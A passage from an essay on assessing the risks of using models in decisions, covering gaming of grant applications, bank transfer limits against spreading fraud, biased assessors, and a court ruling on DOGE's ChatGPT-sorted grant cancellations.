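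The defender can start by checking whether the guess about the cost of gaming affects the outcome. With grants it hardly does, because gaming an application for a $349,000 award would still be worthwhile if it cost $1,000 instead of nothing.

In other cases the decision depends on a guess about how far an attack can spread. Suppose a bank limits transfers to $500 a day per account and notices thefts after two days. If an attack works on ten accounts, the bank loses $10,000, but if it works on 10,000 accounts, the loss is $10 million. A bank that can bear a loss of $1 million would have to know whether an attack can spread to more than 1,000 accounts. Where a limit on the total is possible, it is more reliable than a guess, so the bank would do better to limit suspicious transfers from all accounts together to $500,000 a day, if it can recognise them. If it can't, the limit has to cover all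 transfers to new recipients, which will delay some honest customers.

The people who answer the questions may also want a particular result. A manager who has already bought the model can assume that attacks are rare and that staff will check every output, which moves the problem up a class or two. An outsider should therefore answer the questions separately. If several teams sorted the same ten problems independently, their disagreements would show which questions are too vague. Comparing their answers with losses over the next few years would show whether the classes predict them.

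Another weakness is that the questions cover only the model's errors, not those of whoever would decide without it. This can make the procedure too cautious, as in the clinic without a doctor, so the defender should estimate both sets of errors.

The procedure also assumes that somebody should be making the decision. Murray, reporting on a talk by Narayanan at MIT, describes tools that work exactly as claimed but that people use to do harm. The judge in the humanities case objected to DOGE cancelling grants at all, and to grants being cancelled for the viewpoints they expressed. Under her ruling, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had sorted all 1,163 projects correctly.
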